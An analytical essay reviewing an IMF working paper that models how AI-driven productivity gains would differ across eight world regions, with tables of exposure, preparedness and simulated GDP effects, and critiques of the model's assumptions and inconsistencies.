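# The IMF "Mind the Gap" model of AI and productivity across countries

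## The paper's question and the structure of its world economy

Estimates of how much artificial intelligence (AI) will raise productivity across a whole economy have mostly covered one country at a time, usually the United States. In April 2025, seven economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) examined the whole world in *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025). They estimate how much each group of countries would gain if AI made firms more productive, and how trade, exchange rates and lending between the groups would change. They conclude that advanced economies would gain most, possibly more than twice as much as low-income countries.

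Antonio Garcia Pascual wrote the paper with Eugenio Cerutti, Philippe Wingender, Marina M. Tavares, Giovanni Melina, Longji Li and Yosuke Kido. The cover lists all seven alphabetically, and the paper does not specify who did which part. Garcia Pascual is a deputy division chief at the IMF. According to the IMF's undated staff biography, *Antonio Garcia Pascual*, he works in the Global Markets Analysis Division, which is responsible for the Fund's Global Financial Stability Report, and previously spent ten years at Barclays.

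"Mind the Gap" is a working paper, a format in which IMF staff publish research in progress to invite comment. A disclaimer on the cover says the views are the authors' own, as does one on the short version they wrote for the economics site VoxEU in May 2025. The forecasting tools belong to the IMF, but the conclusions are not its official position.

### Productivity, and the two stages of the method

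Total factor productivity (TFP) is the output obtained from given amounts of labour and capital. If an insurer settles more claims this year than last with the same staff and the same computers, its TFP has risen. The textbook version, which the authors use for two of their three sectors, is the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, α is the share of income that goes to capital, and A is TFP. If A rises by 2%, output immediately rises by 2% with the same people and machines. But capital now earns more, so firms invest until the return falls back to normal, and output grows further. If α is one third, a common textbook value, output ends up roughly 3% higher. This is why a model like this one produces output gains that are larger than the productivity gains assumed in it.

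A productivity gain in one country affects others in several ways. That country's goods get cheaper, which helps foreign buyers but hurts foreign competitors. Its people get richer and buy more imports. Its firms want to invest more, so they compete for the world's savings and may push up interest rates for other countries. A country with no AI gain of its own could end up better or worse off, and working out which requires a model that includes all these effects.

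The authors therefore work in two stages. First they calculate a productivity shock for each region and sector, meaning a rise in TFP from AI, based on the sector's exposure to AI, the country's preparedness for it, and access to chips and data. Then they feed the shocks into a simulated world economy and trace the effects on output, prices, trade and lending. The simulation takes the shocks as given, so it cannot correct mistakes in them.

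### Households, firms and governments in GIMF

The simulated economy is the IMF's Global Integrated Monetary and Fiscal model, or GIMF. *The Global Integrated Monetary and Fiscal Model (GIMF)* (Laxton, Mursula and colleagues, 2010) sets out its theory. It is a "dynamic general equilibrium" model, in which the markets for goods, labour and savings in every region must stay consistent with one another year after year as people plan ahead. The IMF uses it for policy analysis, risk analysis and its regular surveillance of member economies. Every result is a deviation from a steady state, the path the economy would follow without the shock.

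Each region has two groups of households. Saving households look ahead, decide how much to work, spend and save, and hold bonds. In the standard version, their planning horizon is 20 years, according to the Bank of Finland's *Global integrated monetary and fiscal model* (2013), a plain-language guide to GIMF. Constrained households have no savings or credit, so they spend their whole income every year. The mix affects when spending rises, because saving households spend more once they expect AI to raise their incomes, before the extra output exists, while constrained households wait for the money. *The Price of De-Risking* (Cerdeiro, Kamali and colleagues, 2024), which used GIMF to study a retreat from trade between China and the richer economies, put the constrained share at a quarter of households in the United States, the European Union and China, and at half in India and Indonesia.

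Each firm sells a slightly different product and has the market power to charge more than the cost of making one more unit. This markup is 20% in most of the economy and 25% in the AI-intensive sector, where the authors expect network effects and winner-take-all competition. They report that their results hold with other values for the AI-intensive sector's markup. Changing a price is costly, so firms do it gradually. In the first years, a surge in demand raises output to some extent, while prices rise only slowly.

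Firms invest by buying capital goods at home and abroad. Expanding quickly costs more, so they expand gradually. Their retained earnings do not cover the full cost, so they also borrow, and lenders charge a risk premium that rises with a firm's debt relative to its own funds. A productivity gain that makes a firm more valuable also makes its borrowing cheaper, so it invests even more. Economists call this loop the financial accelerator.

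Policy follows fixed rules. Central banks raise interest rates when they forecast inflation above target. Governments cushion the economy in the short run, but over time they have to keep public debt from growing without limit relative to GDP. Monetary policy affects the economy for the first five to ten years but has no effect on real output in the long run. The paper's main results are for year ten, when most of these short-run effects should have faded and the results should mostly reflect productivity and accumulated capital.

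### Three sectors and eight regions

Standard GIMF has a tradable and a non-tradable sector. The AI paper uses an extension called GIMF-GVC, for "global value chains", which adds a third sector whose firms buy inputs from one another across borders. This sector can represent different industries. Wingender, Yao and colleagues (2024) used it for the car industry in *Europe's Shift to Electric Vehicles Amid Intensifying Global Competition*. Six months later, the AI paper, which Wingender also co-wrote, used it for eight industries: pharmaceuticals, computers and electronics, air transport, publishing and broadcasting, telecommunications, IT services, finance and insurance, and professional and scientific services.

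"Mind the Gap" calls this the AI-intensive sector. It groups the traded industries whose workers are most exposed to AI, whether or not they use it yet. Airlines are included, but schools and hospitals are in the non-tradable sector because few people buy their services across borders. That sector also includes construction, shops, property, utilities and public administration. The tradable sector contains the remaining industries: farming, mining, most of manufacturing, land and sea transport, hotels and restaurants.

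The sector sizes come from input-output tables from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. All figures below are percentages, and the last three columns add up to each region's GDP.

| Region | Share of world GDP | Non-tradable | Tradable | AI-intensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.1 | 68.0 | 15.6 | 16.3 |
| EU and Switzerland | 18.2 | 64.2 | 22.9 | 12.9 |
| Other advanced economies | 17.4 | 66.1 | 19.7 | 14.1 |
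| China | 16.8 | 60.0 | 27.9 | 12.1 |
| Emerging Asia, Central Asia, Russia | 8.5 | 55.7 | 33.6 | 10.7 |
| Emerging Latin America, Middle East, Africa | 7.1 | 61.3 | 30.0 | 8.7 |
| Low-income countries | 1.5 | 51.6 | 36.5 | 11.9 |
| Rest of the world | 5.5 | 56.3 | 37.3 | 6.4 |

The paper is not quite consistent about the number of regions. Its text refers to seven and describes the rest of the world as mainly representing low-income countries (LICs), but its table of region sizes has eight columns, including a separate one for LICs. In the VoxEU column *The global impact of AI*, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues count "seven large regions, as well as the rest of the world", which fits the table.

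Some of the groupings are odd. Saudi Arabia, for example, is in the same group as Japan, Britain and Korea, the other advanced economies. The LIC group has only eight countries (Bangladesh, Cambodia, Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire, Laos, Myanmar, Nigeria and Senegal), which together produce 1.5% of world output. Every country the paper does not list belongs to the rest of the world.

In the last column of the table, the AI-intensive sector accounts for 11.9% of GDP in LICs and 12.1% in China, so its size would not explain a large Chinese lead over LICs in the simulations. The share is clearly higher in the United States, at 16.3%. But the non-tradable sector is by far the largest everywhere, so AI's effects on shops, offices and hospitals will influence the totals more than its effects on software companies.

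### How trade connects the regions

Regions trade four kinds of product: finished consumption goods, finished investment goods, tradable inputs and AI-intensive inputs. The model tracks each flow between each pair of regions, so it treats a change in Chinese demand for American software separately from a change in European demand. Flows respond to demand, supply and relative prices.

AI-intensive inputs differ from the rest because the firms that make them also use them. Cerdeiro and colleagues give the example of chips, which go into computers that consumers buy and also into car parts that other manufacturers buy. This is called roundabout production, and it magnifies productivity gains. Suppose a sector spends half its budget on its own kind of output, and wages and the cost of capital are fixed. If every firm in the sector becomes 1% more efficient, its price falls by 1%. This makes its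 inputs 1% cheaper, which lowers the price by another 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on until the total reaches 2%. When some of those inputs come from abroad, part of the gain goes abroad.

Only the AI-intensive sector works this way. Firms in the other two sectors produce with labour and capital alone, and the authors had to reassign the flows of intermediate goods in the OECD data to fit this assumption. A hospital in the model therefore cannot subscribe to a foreign AI service as a running cost. It can benefit from cheaper AI-intensive products only when they are part of the equipment it invests in. This looks like a real limitation for a study of AI, because many organisations get AI by subscribing to a foreign company's service.

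The elasticity of substitution measures how readily buyers switch between suppliers. It is the percentage by which the quantity bought from one supplier, relative to another, falls when its relative price rises by 1%. Cerutti and colleagues set it at 1.5 for consumption goods, investment goods and tradable inputs, and at 0.6 for AI-intensive ones. The same values apply to the choice between domestic and foreign products and the choice among foreign regions.

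Suppose that foreign products become 10% more expensive relative to domestic ones. At an elasticity of 1.5, buyers cut the foreign quantity by about 13% relative to the domestic one, so the foreign supplier's relative revenue falls. At 0.6, they cut it by less than 6%, and the supplier's relative revenue rises by about 4%. A region that becomes cheaper therefore wins a larger share of spending only if the elasticity is above 1. Below 1, it sells somewhat more but its share of spending shrinks, so more of the benefit of its efficiency passes to its customers.

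The authors justify the low figure on the grounds that firms are tied to particular suppliers and that such production needs computing equipment and programmers that firms cannot replace quickly. Cerdeiro and colleagues explain that when buyers cannot easily switch, prices and exchange rates have to move further as a result to absorb a shock.

The elasticity of 0.6 is low even compared with other uses of this model. Cerdeiro and colleagues used 0.8 for their value-chain sector, and Wingender and colleagues used 1.2 for cars. The electric-vehicle paper also ran a second, long-run trade model, with a trade elasticity of 5 for telecommunications, information services and finance, and more than 8 for pharmaceuticals. Part of the difference comes from the time horizon, since firms bound by contracts this year can switch suppliers later. But ten years is a long time to be tied to a software supplier,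 so 0.6 seems somewhat doubtful for results that far ahead. Any error matters less because the trade flows are small, with AI-intensive exports between 1.2% and 3.5% of GDP in every region.

### How capital connects them

A region's current account is its saving minus its investment. When AI makes investment more attractive, a region may want to invest more than its residents save. For example, if American firms invest an extra $100 billion and Americans save an extra $60 billion, the remaining $40 billion has to come from abroad. America's current account falls by $40 billion, and so do its net foreign assets, which are what its residents own abroad minus what they owe there.

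Regions cannot all borrow from abroad at once, because the world as a whole has nobody to borrow from. In the long run, the world real interest rate (the rate after inflation) settles where global saving equals global investment. If AI raises demand for investment everywhere, the rate rises until some people save more and some projects are no longer profitable. Regions with small AI gains then pay more to borrow because of gains elsewhere.

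The real exchange rate, the price of one region's goods and services relative to another's in a common currency, brings each region's trade into line with its borrowing or lending. A region that borrows must import more than it exports, and its exchange rate adjusts until buyers at home and abroad make purchases that produce that deficit. Productivity also affects the exchange rate by changing production costs, and it can move the rate in the opposite direction from borrowing or lending.

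The model allows only a narrow kind of capital to cross borders. In standard GIMF, as the Bank of Finland describes it, the only international asset is a one-year bond in US dollars. Interest rates in two regions can differ by the expected change in the exchange rate plus a country risk premium. The model also starts with balanced trade in every region, with exports and imports each equal to 10.7% of GDP in the United States and 32.8% in LICs, although the real United States runs a large trade deficit.

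### Ownership, jobs and the spread of technology

GIMF has no foreign ownership of firms, so a company's profits go to households in the region where it produces. In reality, if an American firm runs a profitable AI business in Lagos, much of the profit goes to its shareholders in the United States, and a 25% markup in the AI-intensive sector makes those profits substantial. GDP counts output where it is produced, so this matters less for the paper's GDP figures than for any conclusion about incomes. I think leaving out foreign ownership overstates incomes in poorer countries, which own few of the companies concerned.

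The model leaves out foreign investment in factories and offices for the same reason. To simulate Chinese carmakers building plants in Europe, Wingender and colleagues had to approximate the effects by making borrowing cheaper for Europe's car sector and cutting its markup, as new competitors would.

The model has no explicit unemployment and does not account for people leaving the workforce. Workers move freely between sectors within a region but not between regions, so each region has a single wage. If AI lets banks manage with fewer clerks, the clerks find work in construction or retail at the going wage, without retraining or months without pay. The electric-vehicle paper, which has the same labour market, acknowledged that it could not capture the cost of such moves. Leaving out that cost makes the output gains from AI look smoother than they would be, at least in the early years.

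Trade does not spread know-how either. Wingender and colleagues point out that trade barriers in their version of the model cannot change how productive a sector becomes, for instance through learning by doing. Applied to AI, this means a Senegalese firm that buys American software gets a cheaper input but learns nothing from it. Each country's TFP gain from AI is fixed before the simulation begins, and trade, borrowing and investment do not change it.

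## How each country and sector is assigned a productivity gain

The productivity shocks that enter GIMF come from a formula with four inputs. Cerutti and colleagues calculated two of them, exposure and preparedness, from data. They assumed the other two, which are each region's access to chips, data and AI infrastructure, and the size of the gain in one benchmark country. The assumed benchmark gain sets the overall size of AI's effect, so the paper's global estimates depend mainly on that assumption. The data determine only how regions and sectors compare with one another.

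### The formula

The authors first calculate a shock for each region by comparing it with the benchmark country:

Shock(region) = Shock(benchmark) × [Preparedness(region) × Exposure(region)] ÷ [Preparedness(benchmark) × Exposure(benchmark)] × Access(region)

A region with half the benchmark's preparedness, the same exposure and full access gets half the gain. The authors then adjust the regional shock for each of the three sectors:

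Shock(region, sector) = Shock(region) × Exposure(region, sector) ÷ Exposure(region)

Region-wide exposure multiplies the shock in one equation and divides it in the other, so it cancels when the two are combined:

Shock(region, sector) = Shock(benchmark) × [Preparedness(region) × Exposure(region, sector)] ÷ [Preparedness(benchmark) × Exposure(benchmark)] × Access(region)

A sector's gain depends on its own exposure to AI, not on the rest of the economy. Banks in a poor country get the same gain regardless of how many people there work on farms. The size of the farm sector affects the country's overall gain later, when the model weights each sector's gain by size and adds them up.

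Access is 1 everywhere in the baseline scenario, so it has no effect. In one alternative scenario, it is 0.5 for low-income countries and for emerging markets other than China, which halves their gains. The 0.5 is an assumption meant to represent possible export restrictions, not an estimate.

Only the benchmark shock changes from year to year, so every region starts to gain at the same time and gets a fixed fraction of the benchmark gain each year. In this model, poor countries gain less from AI than rich ones but no later, even though new technologies often reach them with a delay.

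### Exposure

The measure of exposure starts from an index that Felten, Raj and Seamans published in 2021. They compared ten applications of AI with 52 human abilities, and weighted each match by how important and complex the ability is in each occupation. An occupation scores high if it relies on abilities that AI also has, whether AI would help the worker or replace them. Judges and clerical workers, for example, are both highly exposed, but society is unlikely to let AI decide court cases unsupervised, while clerks could lose their jobs to it (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, *Gen-AI*, 2024).

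The IMF economists count an occupation as highly exposed if its score is above the median. They then apply this to employment data from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour:

Exposure(region, sector) = workers in highly exposed occupations ÷ all workers in that sector

The median cut is crude because it counts jobs just above the line in full and excludes those just below it. The index only ranks occupations by their relative exposure, so a score above the median does not measure how much of the work AI can do. The underlying descriptions are of American jobs, so the method assumes that a bank clerk in Lagos does much the same work as one in Chicago.

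### Preparedness

The IMF's AI Preparedness Index has four components: digital infrastructure, innovation and economic integration, human capital and labour market policies, and regulation and ethics. Each component combines several indicators, some from official statistics and some from surveys of perceptions. Cazzaniga and colleagues put every indicator on a scale from 0 to 1:

Score = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

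The IMF's AI Preparedness Index averages the indicators within each component, then averages the four components. The United States scores 0.77 and China scores 0.64. China matches the United States on digital infrastructure, and about half of the gap between them comes from regulation and ethics.

Cazzaniga and colleagues also tried weighting the indicators within each component by a statistical method instead of taking simple averages, and the results barely changed. They also found that countries with higher scores tend to have more workers in information and communications. This supports the index as a rough ranking. But the formula also relies on the ratios between scores, because it treats a country with half the score as able to get half the gain. Those ratios have no natural meaning, since a score of zero on an indicator only means that a country came last. Adding 0.1 to every country's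 score would leave the ranking unchanged but raise LICs from 45% to 52% of the American score.

Regional averages hide large differences too. Pakistan (0.37) and Malaysia (0.63) are in the same region, so both get its average of 0.50. Countries that the paper does not list get the values for low-income countries. Taiwan is not listed, so it gets these values even though it is a centre of advanced chipmaking.

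### How the regions compare

The paper's exposure and preparedness scores are enough to calculate the ratios between regions' gains, which the paper does not print. The last four columns below show each region's gain as a percentage of the US gain, assuming unrestricted access. The whole-economy column weights the sectors by their shares of GDP.

| Region | Preparedness | Exposure: tradable / non-tradable / AI-intensive | Tradable gain | Non-tradable gain | AI-intensive gain | Whole economy |
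|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.77 | 0.43 / 0.67 / 0.85 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Other advanced economies | 0.73 | 0.36 / 0.56 / 0.77 | 79 | 79 | 86 | 79 |
| EU and Switzerland | 0.68 | 0.40 / 0.60 / 0.82 | 82 | 79 | 85 | 78 |
| China | 0.64 | 0.30 / 0.43 / 0.58 | 58 | 53 | 57 | 52 |
| Emerging Latin America, Middle East, Africa | 0.50 | 0.24 / 0.46 / 0.72 | 36 | 45 | 55 | 41 |
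| Emerging Asia, Central Asia, Russia | 0.50 | 0.18 / 0.41 / 0.72 | 27 | 40 | 55 | 36 |
| Low-income countries | 0.35 | 0.17 / 0.47 / 0.72 | 18 | 32 | 39 | 27 |

Preparedness in low-income countries (LICs) is 45% of the US level (0.35 ÷ 0.77). In the AI-intensive sector, their exposure is 85% of the US level (0.72 ÷ 0.85), and multiplying the two ratios gives a productivity gain 39% as large as the US gain. In non-tradables, their exposure is 70% of the US level and their gain is 32% of the US gain. Low preparedness explains most of the gap in both of these sectors. In tradables, which include farming, LICs have only 40% of US exposure and get 18% of the US gain. Lower exposure explains slightly more than half of that gap.

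China's preparedness is 83% of the American level, but its exposure is only 64% to 70% of the American level, so lower exposure is the main reason its productivity gain is smaller. Surprisingly, China's AI-intensive sector is less exposed than the same sector in LICs, possibly because it includes electronics factories, which employ many assembly workers in China. China's non-tradable sector is also slightly less exposed than the same sector in LICs.

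"Mind the Gap" is inconsistent about how prepared low-income countries (LICs) are. A footnote on the scenario with better preparedness puts their starting score at 0.38 instead of 0.35, which would make their gains 20%, 35% and 42% of the US gains. The footnote then raises the score to 0.48, supposedly the level of the best-prepared country in the group, but none of the eight listed LICs scores above 0.40. The footnote probably uses a wider group of countries.

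### Where the benchmark comes from

The benchmark gains come from simulations of the British economy in which, Cerutti and colleagues report, AI raises TFP by between 1.3% and 3.4% over ten years. They credit the simulations to Cazzaniga and colleagues and to the then-forthcoming *AI Adoption and Inequality* (2025), by Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli. Tavares also co-wrote "Mind the Gap".

In the British model, AI allows capital to take over tasks from workers. Since nobody knows how many, Rockall and colleagues assume that AI will raise capital's share of national income by 5.5 percentage points, as much as it rose in Britain between 1980 and 2014. They also assume that a worker costs about 1.3 times as much as a machine for a task that either can do, so automating the task saves roughly a quarter of its cost. These assumptions largely determine the result. Multiplying 5.5% of the economy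 by a saving of roughly a quarter gives about 1.4%, the TFP gain they report for their basic version. The low benchmark therefore rests on the assumption that AI will have about as large an effect as the last wave of automation.

Rockall and colleagues report a gain of 1.4%, not 1.3% or 3.4%. This is the difference between long-run states dated 2014 and 2048, and it rises to 1.7% when firms choose how much AI to adopt. The high benchmark of 3.4% seems to come from Cazzaniga and colleagues, whose most optimistic scenario raises TFP by almost 4%, mostly in the first ten years. In that scenario, they set AI to add about 1.5 percentage points a year to workers' productivity growth, near the low end of estimates from studies of firms. Output rises by 16% in the long run, compared with 12.2% in a similar scenario in the 2025 paper, so the high benchmark may reflect an earlier version of the model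 that produced larger gains.

Cerutti and colleagues then use their formula to convert the British gains into American gains of 1.5% and 4.3%. The conversion factor should be the same for both, but the printed figures give 1.15 for the low gain and 1.26 for the high one. Rounding can explain the difference only if every figure was close to the edge of its rounding range, in which case a factor of about 1.235 would fit both.

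It is also unclear why the American gain should be larger. American preparedness is only 5% higher than Britain's score of 0.73, so most of the increase must come from exposure. Yet Cazzaniga and colleagues found that almost 70% of British jobs are highly exposed, compared with 60% of American ones. With those shares, the American gains would be about 1.2% and 3.1%, and other regions' gains would shrink in proportion. The shares come from detailed national surveys rather than the ILO data, which may explain the conflict. "Mind the Gap" may also have used average exposure in Britain's region, the other advanced economies. That would give a factor of about 1.27, which fits the high figure but not the low one.

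### Acemoglu against Aghion and Bunel

Cerutti and colleagues defend their benchmark by comparing it with two estimates that differ almost tenfold, though both use the same version of Hulten's theorem. Acemoglu (2025) explains in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* that the economy-wide productivity gain is the share of tasks affected times the average cost saving on those tasks. If AI affects 5% of the economy and cuts costs there by 20%, productivity rises by about 1%.

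The IMF paper lists the inputs to both estimates but leaves out a step. Acemoglu's inputs, as listed, multiply to 1.2% and not to about 0.7%. Those of Aghion and Bunel's *AI and Growth* (2024) multiply to 12% and not to their median estimate of 6.8%. The missing factor is labour's share of costs, which *AI Economics* (2026) includes in its version of the formula. If wages are 57% of costs and AI cuts them by 27%, total costs fall by only about 15%. A labour share of 0.57 reproduces both results:

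Acemoglu: 20% of tasks exposed × 23% of those profitable to automate × 27% labour-cost saving × 0.57 = 0.7%

Aghion and Bunel: 60% × 50% × 40% × 0.57 = 6.8%

Acemoglu's figure varies slightly between sources. The abstract of the April 2024 draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), has an upper limit of 0.71%, while the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) gives 0.66%. The IMF paper lists one of the inputs, Acemoglu's share of profitable tasks, as 23% in one footnote and 50% in another. Only 23% fits the result, since 50% would raise it to about 1.5%.

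Aghion and Bunel disagree with Acemoglu most over how many tasks AI can affect. Their figure is three times his. Acemoglu counts a task as exposed only if AI would affect more than half of the activities in it. Aghion and Bunel also expect about twice as large a share of exposed tasks to be profitable to automate, and savings about one and a half times as large. They base their savings estimate on experiments published in 2023. Acemoglu argues in his draft that such evidence could exaggerate the gains because it comes from tasks that are easy to learn and have clear measures of success. However, the experiments tested much weaker AI than is available now.

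The IMF's American benchmarks of 1.5% and 4.3% fall between the two estimates. The higher benchmark is only about 0.4 percentage points a year, and other estimates are well above that. Aghion and Bunel also compared AI with past technological revolutions and estimated a gain of 0.8 to 1.3 points a year. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) projects gains for 65 American industries and finds that AI could add up to 0.9 points a year over the next decade. The "high" scenario therefore looks moderate, and the IMF's range is too narrow to cover the disagreement among economists.

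### Problems with the form of the rule

Gains in the formula are proportional to the number of exposed workers, whereas Acemoglu weights exposed jobs by their wages. The difference probably matters most in poor countries, where an accountant may earn several times as much as a farm worker. If the exposed 17% of workers in LICs' tradable sector earned three times as much as the others, they would receive 38% of the sector's wages, and weighting by wages would more than double its exposure. American exposure would rise too, but by a smaller proportion if the pay gap there is no larger. Counting workers may therefore understate what LICs could gain.

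Multiplying preparedness by exposure also compounds disadvantages. This is partly justified, since a country with no electricity would gain nothing from AI however many office workers it had. But "Mind the Gap" does not estimate the relationship from data, and other rules are just as plausible. If the scarcer of the two inputs alone determined the gain, low-income countries would get 40% of the American gain in tradables, more than double the 18% that the formula gives them.

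The formula leaves out wages, although they affect whether AI is worth buying. Rockall and colleagues point out that where labour is cheap, firms may sensibly keep using workers for tasks that machines could do. In the version of their model where firms choose how much AI to adopt, they adopt more to replace expensive workers. Applying this across countries would reduce the gains in LICs and widen the gap.

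"Mind the Gap" also assumes that AI raises TFP at no cost to firms, whereas firms in the Rockall model pay to adopt it. If a Kenyan company saves $100 in labour costs by using an American AI service that charges $30, Kenya gains only $70 and the other $30 is American revenue. Leaving out the price therefore overstates the gains of countries that import AI relative to those that sell it.

"Mind the Gap" warns that its measure of exposure may be too low for China. The measure is based on workers, but AI could also make robots and other machines more productive, and China has a large manufacturing sector. If China's tradable sector were as exposed as the American one, its productivity gain would rise from 58% to 83% of the American gain.

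## What the simulations show about output, trade and capital flows

With full access to AI everywhere, world GDP after ten years is nearly 4% above what it would otherwise have been in the high productivity gain case, and 1.3% above in the low case. Cerutti and colleagues put the underlying rise in world total factor productivity at 2.4% in the high case and 0.8% in the low case.

GDP rises more than TFP, mainly because firms add capital when it earns more. Adding capital takes time, so the gap widens. After five years of the high case, TFP is up 1.8% and GDP is up 2.4%, a gain one-third larger. By year ten, GDP has risen about 1.6 times as much as TFP.

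But the world TFP figures look too low. In the high case, the formula gives the United States a gain of 4.3% and gives each other region a fixed fraction of that. Weighting these gains by each region's GDP gives a world gain of about 3.0%, rather than the reported 2.4%. A simple average of the eight regions, which counts the low-income group as heavily as the United States, gives exactly 2.4% in the high case and 0.8% in the low case. If the paper used that average, AI raises world GDP by about 1.3 or 1.4 times as much as it raises GDP-weighted productivity.

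The simulations use an optimistic timeline, with three quarters of the ten-year productivity gain arriving in the first five years. Cerutti and colleagues acknowledge that new technologies can slow productivity at first, as happened when factories moved from steam to electricity, and that their simulations leave this out. As a precedent for the size of the gain, they cite an estimate that information technology added 0.47 percentage points a year to American TFP growth between 1995 and 2006, which is close to their high case.

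### Gains by region

The GDP columns below show the paper's results after ten years, in percent. The TFP column comes from applying the formula to the American gain of 4.3%.

| Region | TFP, high case (calculated) | GDP, high case | GDP, low case |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.3 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Other advanced economies | 3.4 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| EU and Switzerland | 3.3 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| China | 2.2 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
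| Emerging Latin America, Middle East, Africa | 1.8 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Emerging Asia, Central Asia, Russia | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Low-income countries | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Rest of the world | 1.1 | 2.2 | 0.7 |

The figures for the United States are 5.6% and 1.9% in the paper's introduction but 5.4% and 1.8% in its results section. Cerutti and colleagues repeat the 5.4% in their VoxEU column.

In the simulations, productivity rises almost four times as much in the United States as in low-income countries (LICs), but GDP rises only twice as much. The gap is smaller for GDP because of the model's links between regions. LICs trade far more than the United States relative to the size of their economies, so they benefit more from cheaper imports and richer customers abroad.

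The rest of the world gains half a percentage point less than LICs, although both groups have the same preparedness and exposure scores and nearly the same overall TFP gain. The difference must come from the structure of their economies. The AI-intensive sector, where firms magnify any gain by buying one another's output, is 11.9% of GDP in LICs and 6.4% in the rest of the world.

Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) reprint these regional results in a later IMF publication, *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, but point out that the model does not explicitly include the institutional and organisational frictions that slow adoption, such as uncertain regulation, inertia inside firms and lack of trust. Kido co-wrote both papers.

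### Do advanced economies gain more than twice as much?

According to the abstract of "Mind the Gap", AI could add more than twice as much to growth in rich countries as in the poorest ones. The introduction makes a weaker claim, "up to twice".

The weaker claim fits the table better. The United States gains 2.0 times as much as LICs, the other advanced economies 1.7 times, and the EU and Switzerland 1.6 times. The GDP-weighted average for the three is 1.8 times. The stronger claim holds only if the comparison includes the rest of the world, which the paper describes as mainly low-income countries. Compared with that group alone, the American ratio is about 2.5 and the European ratio is 2.0. Compared with that group and the LICs combined, the average ratio for advanced economies is 2.1.

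Expressing the divergence as a ratio also makes it sound larger than it is. In the high case, American GDP rises by 2.6% relative to GDP in low-income countries over ten years, or about a quarter of a percentage point a year. In the low case, the gap widens by less than a tenth of a point a year. A poor country that would otherwise have grown one point faster than the United States would still be catching up, but slightly more slowly.

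### Why inflation rises and then falls

In the simulations, inflation rises modestly at first, even though the productivity gains from AI make goods cheaper to produce. Inflation falls later.

People in the model foresee the productivity gains from AI, so households that save start spending more straight away, and firms order equipment to prepare for higher sales. Demand therefore grows before the economy can produce enough to meet it, and inflation rises. Central banks respond by raising interest rates modestly. Later, the new equipment and further productivity gains increase supply more than demand, and inflation falls.

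The initial rise in inflation depends heavily on whether households and firms anticipate the productivity gains from AI. Cerutti and colleagues cite a Bank for International Settlements study in which AI can lower inflation in the short term if the gains come as a surprise. They add that the initial rise could also be smaller in a model with unemployment, because people who lose their jobs to AI spend less.

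Barhoumi and colleagues report that participants at an IMF workshop in December 2025 were unsure, for similar reasons, whether AI would raise or lower prices. The participants expected automation to expand supply and investment to add to demand, while job losses held back household spending. The early rise in inflation is therefore one of the less secure results, because the model assumes that workers who lose a job find another at once.

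### Exchange rates and the inverse Balassa-Samuelson effect

In the simulations, the dollar and other advanced economies' currencies also depreciate modestly in real terms, mostly against those of emerging markets and low-income countries. Textbook theory instead predicts that currencies strengthen in countries with fast productivity growth.

That expectation comes from the Balassa-Samuelson effect. Suppose American factories become 10% more productive while hair salons do not. World markets set the price of the factories' goods, so the factories can afford to pay workers 10% more. Salons have to match that raise or lose their staff, and because each hairdresser cuts no more hair than before, they raise their prices by 10%. American prices rise relative to foreign ones, which is a real appreciation.

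If hairdressers become 10% more productive and factories do not, wages stay the same because the factories cannot afford to pay more. Each haircut takes less labour and costs about 9% less. American prices fall relative to foreign ones, which is a real depreciation. Economists sometimes call this the inverse Balassa-Samuelson effect. Cerutti and colleagues mention South Africa, where productivity grew faster in services, and Mexico, where it fell in the oil industry, as possible real cases.

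"Mind the Gap" argues that the dollar depreciates because AI raises productivity so much in non-tradable services such as health care and education, where the United States has the largest gain. These services become relatively cheaper. Wages rise across the economy because workers can move between sectors, and exporters who have to pay those wages need a weaker currency to stay competitive.

The productivity gains assumed in the model do not fit this explanation well. The textbook mechanism depends on the gap between sectors within each country. In the high case, the formula raises American productivity by about 4.4% in non-tradables and 4.2% in the two traded sectors combined, a gap of 0.2 points. In LICs, the gains are about 1.4% and 0.9%, a gap of 0.5 points. The relative price of services should therefore fall more in LICs than in the United States, and this mechanism alone would probably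 cause LIC currencies to depreciate against the dollar.

The result may be better explained by another feature of the model, which is that foreign buyers do not switch freely between regions' goods. If the United States can produce 4% more of everything, it has to lower its prices to sell the extra output abroad, which causes a real depreciation even if AI helps all sectors equally. The paper does not separate the two effects, so its result is weak evidence that AI in hospitals and schools would lower the dollar.

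One footnote says that the larger share of non-tradables in advanced economies favours "an appreciation of the exchange rate". This is probably a slip, because the paper's argument requires a depreciation.

The dollar strengthened during the last big technology boom, in the late 1990s. Hunt and Rebucci (2003), in *The US Dollar and the Trade Deficit*, used another IMF model to test whether a productivity gain in American tradables could explain the rise. They found that this mechanism, the Balassa-Samuelson effect, explained only part of it, and added a change in the risk premium, the extra return that investors demand for holding a country's assets. A similar change in investors' demand for American assets could outweigh the modest depreciation in the AI simulations.

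### Which way capital flows

In the simulations, AI moderately improves the current accounts of the United States and other advanced economies. Their currencies weaken, which helps exporters and makes imports more expensive. Higher investment partly offsets this improvement, because firms import equipment and need more funds.

The world's current accounts must add up to zero, so when the balance of advanced economies rises, the combined balance of the other regions must fall. Compared with a world without AI, more saving flows from rich countries to poorer ones, even though rich countries gain more from AI. This means that saving in advanced economies must rise by more than investment. The paper explains the result through exports and imports but does not explain why people would save so much more.

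The IMF has since used GIMF to simulate a different kind of AI boom. In the 2026 External Sector Report, Allen, Caruso Bloeck and colleagues (2026) modelled a boom led by the United States, with rising domestic demand as well as productivity. The dollar again depreciates, but the American current account deficit widens, the opposite of the earlier result. The scenario also includes higher government borrowing, which contributes to the deficit, but the AI boom on its own improves the current accounts of other regions, so it must worsen the American one.

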